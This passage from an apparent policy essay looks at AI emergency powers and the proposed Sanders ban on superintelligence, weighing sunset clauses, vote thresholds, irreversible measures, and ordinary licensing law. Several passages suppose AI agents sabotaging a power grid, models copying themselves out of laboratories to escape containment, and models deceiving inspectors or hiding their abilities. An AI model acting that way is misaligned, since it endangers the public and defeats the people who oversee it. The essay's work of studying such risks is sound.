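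Ordinary disaster law covers any blackout, so the governor opens shelters and sends generators to hospitals without waiting to learn the cause. The same law lets her impose a night curfew in the districts without power. Three days later, engineers from a national laboratory confirm that the harmful commands came from AI agents running on rented servers in two data centres. She needed that finding to declare an AI emergency, and she now declares one.

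| Day after declaration | Step | Power used | Right affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Declaration | Disconnecting the servers | Property, including that of other firms using the same machines |
| 0 to 4 | First response | Night curfew, under disaster law | Freedom of movement |
| 12 | Ratification, by 71 votes to 29 | Inspecting server logs across the state for copies of the agents | Privacy of the servers' customers |
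| 70 | Renewal fails, with 56 votes for and 44 against | A request to keep inspecting | Privacy |
| 72 | Expiry | None | Firms recover their servers and can claim compensation |

By the ratification vote on day 12, electricity is back and the governor has lifted the curfew. She asks legislators for the power to inspect server logs and the power to read the private messages of the developer's researchers without a warrant. They grant the first for sixty days but refuse the second because a judge can issue a warrant within hours. This follows the rule in the Siracusa Principles that exceptional measures are allowed only when ordinary ones are inadequate.

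Inspectors find one live copy of the agents on day 20 and nothing afterwards. On day 70 the governor has 56 votes to continue the inspections. Cato's rule requires a simple majority, so they would continue if legislators accepted her evidence as fresh. Ackerman's rule now requires 60 votes, so the inspections stop two days later. If another copy remains undetected, the state has lost a useful tool. But investigators can still get a warrant for any server they have reason to suspect, and by the third month that is probably a better way to search than reading everybody's logs.

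The United States could not derogate from the Covenant over this blackout, because it threatens only one region and not the whole population. The government also wouldn't need to, because the treaty already allows proportionate limits on movement to protect public order, and a short curfew qualifies.

On day 72, the governor's allies need 60 votes to continue the inspections for two months, but only 51 to make them permanent through an ordinary law. Requiring more votes for each extension therefore gives a determined majority a reason to move emergency powers into ordinary law, as happened with most of the Patriot Act's temporary powers. A state constitution could close this loophole by requiring every power first granted during an emergency to expire about a year after the emergency ends, so that legislators would have to vote again when they were calmer.

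### A danger with no last day

Everyone can see when the blackout ends, but if the governor had declared an emergency over extinction risk itself, no engineer could ever have told her that the emergency was over.

Emergency powers should cover specific incidents, such as AI agents getting into the power grid or a developer being unable to shut down its model. Permanent law should address the underlying risk, because that risk is ongoing.

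Pennsylvania's governor declared an emergency over opioid deaths in January 2018 and kept renewing it until August 2021, when the legislature used its new power to refuse an extension. People were still dying of overdoses, but the state had had more than three years to put whatever measures it still needed into ordinary law.

The worry that a dangerous system would give too little warning is a good argument for preventive laws but not for preventive emergency powers, because a power that has to exist for decades before anything happens isn't meaningfully temporary.

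Fixed terms and rising vote thresholds both withstand this objection if an incident triggers the powers. A clause that ends a power "when the danger has passed" does not, because with AI that day may never come, and the people who hold the power would probably be the ones to announce it. The objection that 21 legislators could end the exceptional powers is also weaker than it looked, because a majority could still pass ordinary laws against the same danger. The middle stage is not very demanding for Congress either, since most bills already need 60 votes to get past a Senate filibuster.

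### Evidence that the companies hold

Cato's trigger depends on independent findings, but the evidence for them often belongs to the company under suspicion. Everyone would notice the hypothetical blackout, whereas perhaps a dozen employees would know if a model tried to copy itself out of a laboratory.

Most of what the public learned about the containment failures of 2026 came from the organisations responsible for them. By late August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute had all announced serious ones (LawAI, 2026). Britain would naturally ask an expert public body like the institute for an independent finding, so the institute may sometimes have to examine its own failures.

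American law does little to give examiners access to AI models before release. The Federation of American Scientists explains that a June 2026 executive order asks companies to submit unreleased frontier models to the government up to thirty days before their trusted partners receive them. Submission is voluntary, and the order rules out compulsory licensing.

A company can hide a danger to protect its sales, or exaggerate one so that the government shuts down a competitor. Officials can also withhold evidence, as they did when they restricted Fable 5 without describing the threat. Ackerman's opposition-led committees would help when officials withhold evidence, but they would see only what the government had, which might be a two-page summary from the company.

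The best answer is an ordinary law, passed beforehand, that makes developers keep detailed logs and lets independent examiners read them. If a company refuses after a suspected escape, the examiners could treat the refusal as grounds for a short order against that company alone. For example, it might have to disconnect the model for 72 hours while a judge decides whether to force it to open its logs. This is hard on a company with a good reason to refuse, such as protecting its customers' medical records, but three days offline is tolerable, and the judge can let the examiners read the logs in private.

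Without such a law, the independent trigger would be nearly useless for incidents inside a company. Examiners would have to repeat the company's account or say they didn't know what had happened, and a governor determined to act would use another legal power that required no findings.

### Whether law binds a frightened government

Posner and Vermeule, two American law professors, doubt that any of these limits would hold. Their *Crisis Governance in the Administrative State* compares the months after September 2001 with the financial crisis of 2008. Congress gave the executive large new powers in both cases, and they conclude that politics rather than legal constraints shaped the result. They draw on Schmitt, who denied that lawmakers could foresee an emergency.

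Posner and Vermeule still see limits on what presidents can do. According to a review in Law & Liberty, their book *The Executive Unbound* holds that the 1973 law meant to restrict presidential wars is a dead letter, but that "politics and public opinion" still prevent the worst abuses. In the University of Chicago Magazine, they call the fear of an American dictator "tyrannophobia". Vermeule (2006) had already applied this kind of doubt about legal limits to Ackerman, arguing in *Self-Defeating Proposals* that Ackerman's diagnosis rules out his remedy. If politicians panic after every attack and pass repressive laws, it is hard to explain why they would adopt a framework that restrains them, or obey it in the next panic.

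There is good evidence against the usual theory that the executive is all-powerful in an emergency. In *The Bound Executive*, Ginsburg and Versteeg (2020) surveyed more than a hundred countries in the first months of the pandemic and found that courts, legislatures and regional governments had been important in constraining national leaders. They suspect that the theory came from studying national security crises and may fit other emergencies badly.

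American courts were slower. According to Reason's *Why Didn't COVID-19 Kill the Constitution?*, judges were as frightened of the virus as everyone else, mostly held back at first, and took more than a year to set clear limits. Both accounts can be right, because a late ruling still constrains the government, even though it doesn't help someone whose shop has already closed.

An AI emergency could look like a pandemic or a war, and officials will have some choice in how they present it. If they blame a blackout on a foreign rival, judges will probably defer to them, as the appeals court in Washington did when the Pentagon cited urgency and war in its dispute with Anthropic. Posner and Vermeule are most likely to be right in such cases.

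The best answer to them is that a well-designed limit works through politics. At present, a president needs only 34 of the 100 senators to protect a national emergency with his veto. If the emergency expired unless Congress approved it, he would need a majority, and his veto would not help him. The emergency would end if too few legislators voted for it, without any judge having to rule against the president. Since 2019, members of both parties have supported bills to set such a limit at thirty days.

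A president could still ignore the expiry of an emergency order, but he needs other people to carry out his orders, and an expired order gives them a reason to refuse. The owner of a data centre would call lawyers and reconnect the servers. A foreign student whose laptop the police wanted to search would be in a much weaker position. The law helps least if the president controls the machines without needing any engineer to agree.

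In answer to Vermeule's puzzle, politicians sometimes limit a power they may one day hold, usually because they fear their opponents will hold it first. In Pennsylvania, the legislature's anger was enough to bring about limits. The best time to limit emergency powers over AI is while nobody knows which party will be in office when the first AI emergency comes.

Expiry by default holds up better against this objection than the other limits in this section. A duty to consult experts or explain the decision in writing is the most vulnerable to it, because an official can comply with a four-page memo.

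### What a time limit can't undo

The firms get their servers back when the governor's emergency ends on day 72, but some measures can't be undone. If officials publish a company's secret safety tests to justify an order, the tests can't be made secret again. If they delete a model and every copy of it, years of work may be lost. If they disconnect a server that a hospital relies on, a patient may die in the first hour, before any legislature meets.

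Time limits can't help that patient, so the safeguard has to apply before officials act. A law could let the governor order reversible emergency measures alone but require a judge's agreement before irreversible ones. It could also require officials to choose a reversible measure when it offers nearly the same protection. For instance, they could seal a dangerous model in storage that nobody can open without a court order, and wait until after a hearing to decide whether to delete it. The data centre could warn hospitals before disconnecting them, even if that gave the agents another twenty minutes.

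Delay can also cause irreversible harm. Someone can steal a stored model, and an agent might be able to copy itself abroad in twenty minutes. In a case that urgent, an official may have to act before she can reach a judge. The law could allow this if she reported it within a day and the state paid for her mistakes. This would keep some of the candour that Gross wants without asking her to break the law.

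That exception should never extend to the rights that allow no derogation. Wrongly deleting a model is a serious loss, but money can make up for part of it. A government can't give back a life or undo torture, and the more officials fear extinction, the more likely they are to believe that their case is the one that justifies killing or torture. An absolute list of forbidden acts therefore withstands this objection better than any deadline does. The drawback is that the list would forbid torturing one engineer even in the imaginary case where doing so would save everyone. A government that accepts the list is betting that officials will wrongly think they are in that case far more often than they will actually be in it.

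### The people outside the emergency

A state could adopt every limit described here and still face the charge that putting extinction risk first sidelines people whom AI already harms. The blackout may even make things worse for the woman whose disability benefit an algorithm stopped. In many American states, a legislature called back for a special session may deal only with the subjects the governor has named. Even with every safeguard in place, legislators could spend the winter voting on emergency rules for server logs while a bill to pay for more appeal officers waits until spring.

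## Managing extinction risk through ordinary law

The second reply to the suspension charge is that governments may not need emergency powers to deal with extinction risk, because they can handle it as they handle nuclear reactors, through statutes, licences and courts. The most ambitious attempt to do this is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced on 3 September 2026 and unveiled on 23 September. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to demand an outright ban on superintelligence.

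### What the Act would ban

The sponsors changed their definition of superintelligence within three weeks. The first summary, as reported in MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, covered any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The later definition, in the press release reproduced in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, requires a system to exceed humans across "most domains" or be capable of destroying or disempowering humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government. A model that programs and drafts contracts as well as a competent graduate might have met the first definition but probably wouldn't meet the second.

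No laboratory can safely test whether a system could overthrow a government, so officials would have to rely on smaller signs of danger. The Act therefore also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, or modify the system's own functions.

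Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has these traits. That seems right, since the sponsors warn in their press release that AI models have created new viruses and can automate the research needed to build smarter AI. Chatbots also mislead users fairly often. If the ban covers every kind of deception, nearly every model on sale would be illegal, but far fewer would be if it covers only models that deceive safety inspectors. American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for people to know what it forbids, so much depends on how precisely the Act defines these traits.

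The table compares the main parts of the Act with American nuclear law, which the sponsors use as a model for their penalties.

| Part of the Act | What it would do | Nuclear counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent ban | Forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence | Private companies may not build atomic weapons |
| Pause | Stop advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has rules in place | Regulators issued no new operating licences for nearly a year after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 |
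| Approval | Make firms submit plans before development and get permission before release | A reactor needs a licence to be built and to run |
| Orders | Let the department have a system disconnected, modified or disabled | Regulators can order a reactor to shut down |
| Penalties | Up to 20 years in prison; forced dissolution of companies | At least 25 years in prison for unlawfully making an atomic weapon |

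Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* explains that the prison terms would apply to certain company decision-makers and to individuals outside companies who broke the law recklessly. Forced dissolution, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", would also hurt innocent employees and customers.

### Whether a severe law suspends anything

The Act would suspend an activity while leaving the law in force. Companies could challenge it in court, and a later Congress could repeal even the "permanent" ban in the usual way. A critic who calls it a state of exception would have to name a rule binding the government that the Act sets aside. Long prison sentences don't meet that condition, since legislatures also set them for robbery.

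Nuclear regulation shows how forceful ordinary law can be. In March 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered five American reactors to shut down because engineers had found an error in the calculations used to check whether their pipes would survive an earthquake. No pipe had broken and nobody had declared an emergency. Existing law let the commission act on a safety problem and let the owners contest its decisions.

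However, a judge following normal procedure can also let fear of a remote chance of extinction outweigh a basic right. In the same month, a federal judge blocked The Progressive magazine from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, although the writer said he had used only unclassified sources. The judge reasoned that wrongly ruling for the magazine could lead to thermonuclear annihilation, after which "the right to publish becomes moot". The government dropped the case six months later, when another publication printed similar information.

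The Act could raise a similar question, because it would forbid distributing banned systems, and posting a model online resembles publishing. In *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab*, an interview for the magazine Merion West, Mattila argues that controls on AI violate the spirit, and perhaps the letter, of the First Amendment, because AI systems are fundamentally code and information. American courts have accepted that source code can be protected speech, though the protection is not absolute. A judge could uphold a ban on releasing a model that helps build pathogens and still strike down a ban on research papers about the model.

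An essay in New Humanist suggests a more demanding standard than legality, which is that democratic laws on AI should be carefully made, debated in public, open to challenge, limited in scope and reversible. The British and American AI safety institutes do poorly on the first two criteria because neither was created by its country's legislature. The Sanders bill would do better on these because Congress would have to debate it. It is weak on scope, because of the precursor traits, and on reversibility, because of the pause.

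The pause ends when the new department is running and has made its rules, so how long the pause lasts would depend on whoever runs the department. In September President Trump told the United Nations, "We will only encourage superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. A president with that view could appoint someone to write weak rules within weeks, while one who feared AI could leave the rules unfinished for years, turning the pause into a ban that Congress had not voted for.

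California has shown how long a conditional pause can last. In 1976 it stopped approving new nuclear power stations until the federal government had approved a way to dispose of their waste permanently. Nearly fifty years later, that approval had not come and the moratorium was still in force. It may have been good policy, but anyone who voted for it expecting a short delay was wrong. A pause on AI could also last much longer than intended, because nobody yet has a reliable test of whether an advanced model is safe. Setting a date by which Congress must vote on the pause again would help prevent this.

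Expiry by default suits powers that officials hold over the public, such as searching premises, better than it suits a ban on building something catastrophic. If the ban on superintelligence expired unless Congress renewed it, a deadlocked Congress could legalise superintelligence by failing to vote. Few people would want a similar clause in the ban on private atomic bombs. A compulsory review would let Congress correct a mistake in the ban without lifting it by accident.

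**Letters and promises**

A voluntary pause avoids prison sentences, but it gives outsiders no power over when a company pauses or resumes. A letter such as "Pacing the Frontier", published in July 2026, does not create a licence that a regulator could withhold or a decision that anyone could appeal, however much support it gathers. A company that agrees with such a letter can slow down, then speed up again when a competitor gets close.

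The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders points out that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had all promised in some form to halt or delay work that advanced faster than their safeguards, and accuses them of not acting on those promises. Anthropic's later halt shows that a company may stop without being forced to. But Casar's complaint still applies. He told reporters that companies were setting limits according to their own tolerance for risk, which "is not how this works in any other industry".

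### Deliberating before the crisis

Elaine Scarry's *Thinking in an Emergency* (2011) attacks the assumption that people in danger must choose between thinking and acting quickly. She argues that leaders who want to act without constraint encourage this assumption because it makes deliberation seem dispensable. She answers that people can do the thinking beforehand and store the results in habits and procedures.

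Scarry's simplest example is cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR). A bystander who finds someone without a heartbeat has only minutes to act, which is too little time to work out what to do. Doctors have already developed, tested and debated the method, and turned it into steps that people can practise on a dummy. Scarry also describes Canadian communities that agree in advance to help one another in disasters, and Switzerland, which has built enough shelter places for its whole population. Her constitutional example is the requirement that Congress declare war. She regards it as a way to make a country deliberate before it kills people, and objects that nuclear weapons have let presidents bypass it.

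For AI, her argument supports writing the procedure for responding to an escaped model now and rehearsing it every year. Data centre staff would practise disconnecting servers, and the regulator would practise warning hospitals and reaching a judge. A drill would also reveal small but dangerous problems, such as an out-of-date telephone number.

CPR works well partly because hearts stop in much the same way each time. An AI system could fail in a way nobody had rehearsed, and officials might waste hours following the wrong plan. But even an unfamiliar failure would raise some predictable questions, such as who may cut the power and who has to be told. Scarry's argument is also a problem for opponents of early regulation, because a legislature that refuses to discuss a danger until it arrives makes a hasty decision by one official more likely.

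Cremer and Kemp want a much wider group to deliberate on proposals for reducing existential risk. They would put these proposals before citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people discuss a question and then vote. They argue that the future of the species belongs to everyone, so experts need a compelling reason to exclude anybody. They also think that diverse groups make better judgements and that voters are unlikely to approve measures that might kill many of them.

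Their second reason is the most open to dispute. It relies partly on a result by the economists Lu Hong and Scott Page, in which a varied group of problem-solvers does better than a group of the best individuals. The result holds only under certain conditions, including that someone in the group can always improve on an answer that isn't the best. If nobody in an assembly can tell whether a model is hiding its abilities, variety won't help them find out. The assembly would be better at questions of value, on which AI engineers have no special authority, such as how long patients should wait for new medicines in return for a given reduction in risk.

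France's citizens' convention on climate shows both the promise of citizens' assemblies and their main weakness, which is that lawmakers don't have to adopt their proposals. From October 2019 to June 2020, 150 people chosen by lot produced 149 proposals. President Macron had promised to pass them on "without filter", but the law that parliament adopted in 2021 was considerably weaker than many of the convention's members wanted. Congress could likewise ignore a plan that an assembly on AI had spent nine months preparing.

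Still, an assembly would fill a gap in the Sanders bill, whose advisory board consists of AI experts. Computer scientists can judge whether a test works, but people who have lost benefits because of an algorithm may notice that the new department has no staff to hear complaints. The assembly could meet during the pause, and Congress could require the department to respond to the assembly's recommendations before approving the first new model.

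### Objections to relying on ordinary law

The obvious objection is that legislatures are too slow. The New Humanist essay quotes Yoshua Bengio's warning that people had decades to respond to climate change but have "no guarantee" of as much time with AI. Congress had made little progress by autumn 2026. The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported that the Sanders bill faced long odds and that lawmakers had struggled to agree even on milder rules.

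Disagreement caused much of that delay. Politicians can create a new department quickly when they agree. President George W. Bush proposed the Department of Homeland Security in June 2002, and it opened in January 2003. It mostly combined existing agencies, though, while an AI department would have to hire scarce experts whom AI companies pay very well. The pause would make this delay less dangerous, because developers would have to wait while the government hired its staff. But the pause can't take effect until Congress passes the bill, which was still in committee when Tom's Guide described it.

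Rivals abroad are a more serious problem. An American law can't stop a Chinese laboratory. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. His bill would direct the government to seek such an agreement and to use export controls in the meantime. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". He had already called for an enforceable deal with China.

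An emergency order wouldn't bind China either, so the objection is to acting alone, and the remedy is a treaty. Cremer and Kemp cite the 1976 convention against using weather modification as a weapon as evidence that countries can give up a technology. The precedent is encouraging, but this technology was easier to give up, because causing rain over an enemy's supply lines never promised nearly as much advantage as governments expect from AI.

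Alarming language may also be what gets a law passed. When Sanders unveiled the bill, he compared AI development to a car speeding towards a cliff and said the driver should brake hard. He told reporters he would rather people call him an alarmist than "a father or grandfather who is asleep at the wheel". A speech about licensing procedures would have attracted much less attention.

Critics can reasonably accept this kind of language from politicians if the resulting law is good. But alarm can make legislators careless about what they pass. The Patriot Act was an ordinary statute, yet the secret searches it authorized became a routine tool in drug cases. The sponsors of an AI law can guard against this by giving the department a narrow list of powers and requiring it to publish how it uses each one.

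### The same criticism for and against regulation

People who want less AI regulation and people who want more both criticise emergency framing. The criticism can't establish both conclusions, so each side must have other reasons for its position.

Mattila, who conducts the Merion West interview, distrusts government intervention in markets. He expects heavy regulation to slow innovation and concentrate power in the firms with the best political connections. His guest, former Cambridge professor David Krueger, initiated the 2023 statement on extinction risk and helped found Britain's AI Safety Institute, but left the institute because he thought its work was inadequate. Krueger thinks human extinction is more likely than not on the present course.

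Mattila nevertheless supports strict controls on nuclear weapons, because he thinks their danger is plain. He accepts severe state power when someone has proved it necessary, and argues that where basic freedoms are at stake "the burden of proof falls on the interventionist". To argue from the dangers of emergency powers that the state should leave AI companies alone, he must also claim that nobody has met that burden and that building a very powerful model is a basic freedom.

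Krueger would dispute both. He asks why anyone should gamble with humanity's future, which in effect puts the burden of proof on the people creating the risk. A company that wants to build a reactor next to a town has to show that it is safe. The disagreement is about whether an AI laboratory is more like that company or a newspaper. Mattila's argument is strong for a student writing software at home, but much weaker for a firm with a billion-dollar data centre.

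Krueger shares the critics' fear of surveillance. He describes three ways forward:

- **"Let it rip."** People use AI as much as they like and hand all their decisions over to it. They then have to hope that its goals are close enough to theirs and that competing incentives balance out.
- **"Lock it down."** The government watches what everybody does with any computer. Krueger calls this dangerous because it concentrates power, and expects it to fail.
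- **Remove the means of building advanced AI.** Governments get rid of the giant data centres, the recent chips and the factories that can make them, but leave consumer devices alone.

He prefers the third because the chips and factories are so concentrated that governments could control them without watching everyone. This is a good answer to the fear of a surveillance state, but owners would lose enormous investments, and patients might wait longer for the medical breakthroughs that Casar also hopes for. Krueger wants to use the time to settle the technical and social questions "to our satisfaction", which sets no date for the controls to end. He also expects an open-source version of any type of system to appear within about a year unless governments stop that type from existing or spreading, so the controls would have to come early.

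New Humanist warns that fear can "harden law into tyranny" but finds that the European Union's AI Act meets most of its democratic tests. It mainly objects that the Act has no firm sunset clauses. A reader who accepts the warning can therefore support one of the world's most extensive AI laws. Opposing such laws altogether would require another argument, such as that regulators usually do more harm than the companies they regulate.

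Critics who focus on present harms have to justify their own proposals too. DAIR and O'Sullivan want disclosure, liability and a say for workers, but the failings of emergency government don't establish the need for any of these. They have to show that existing law leaves people without a remedy and that new rules would provide one. Both are often easy to show, as when an agency stops someone's benefit and can't explain why. But if governments misuse powers over extinction risk, they may also misuse powers over synthetic media, for instance by calling an opponent's satire misinformation. These critics' proposals therefore need the same safeguards that they demand from people who fear superintelligence.

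Mattila and DAIR both worry that power will become concentrated, but Mattila expects regulation to cause this and DAIR expects it to result from leaving companies alone. Either could be right about a particular rule. An expensive licence might keep small firms out of the market, while a requirement to publish training data could help outsiders challenge large firms. The history of emergency powers doesn't show which effect is larger.

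### Urgent action on present harms

People harmed by AI often need help quickly. A woman whose disability benefit has stopped may be unable to pay next week's rent, and it would be absurd to treat her lawyer's request for quick action as authoritarian. If critics distrusted every urgent demand as an "emergency" argument, they would have to reject many of their own demands.

A bill that Sanders introduced in March (U.S. Senate, 2026) would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law protecting the public from the dangers of AI, including harm to workers, privacy and civil rights. Like the pause on advanced AI, the bill would stop an industry until a condition is met, so a critic who objects to the pause on that ground should also object to the bill.

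An urgent demand is more worrying when it includes a request to bypass a check. The woman's lawyer may ask a judge to restore her payments today and hear the ministry's full case next month. He wants a faster decision, but the judge can still refuse. He would be trying to bypass a check if he asked officials to ignore the court because claimants were suffering, even though his cause would be just as good.

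Officials sometimes have to act before hearing the other side. On 30 March 2023, two days after the Future of Life Institute published its pause letter, Italy's data protection authority used an urgent procedure to order OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' personal data. It cited privacy and the lack of age checks, and gave the company twenty days to respond. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it on 28 April after making several changes. The authority acted on present harms under an existing law, and the company got its hearing within weeks. Critics who find that acceptable should also accept an equally short order against a model that has just escaped from its laboratory, if its developer gets the same chance to reply.
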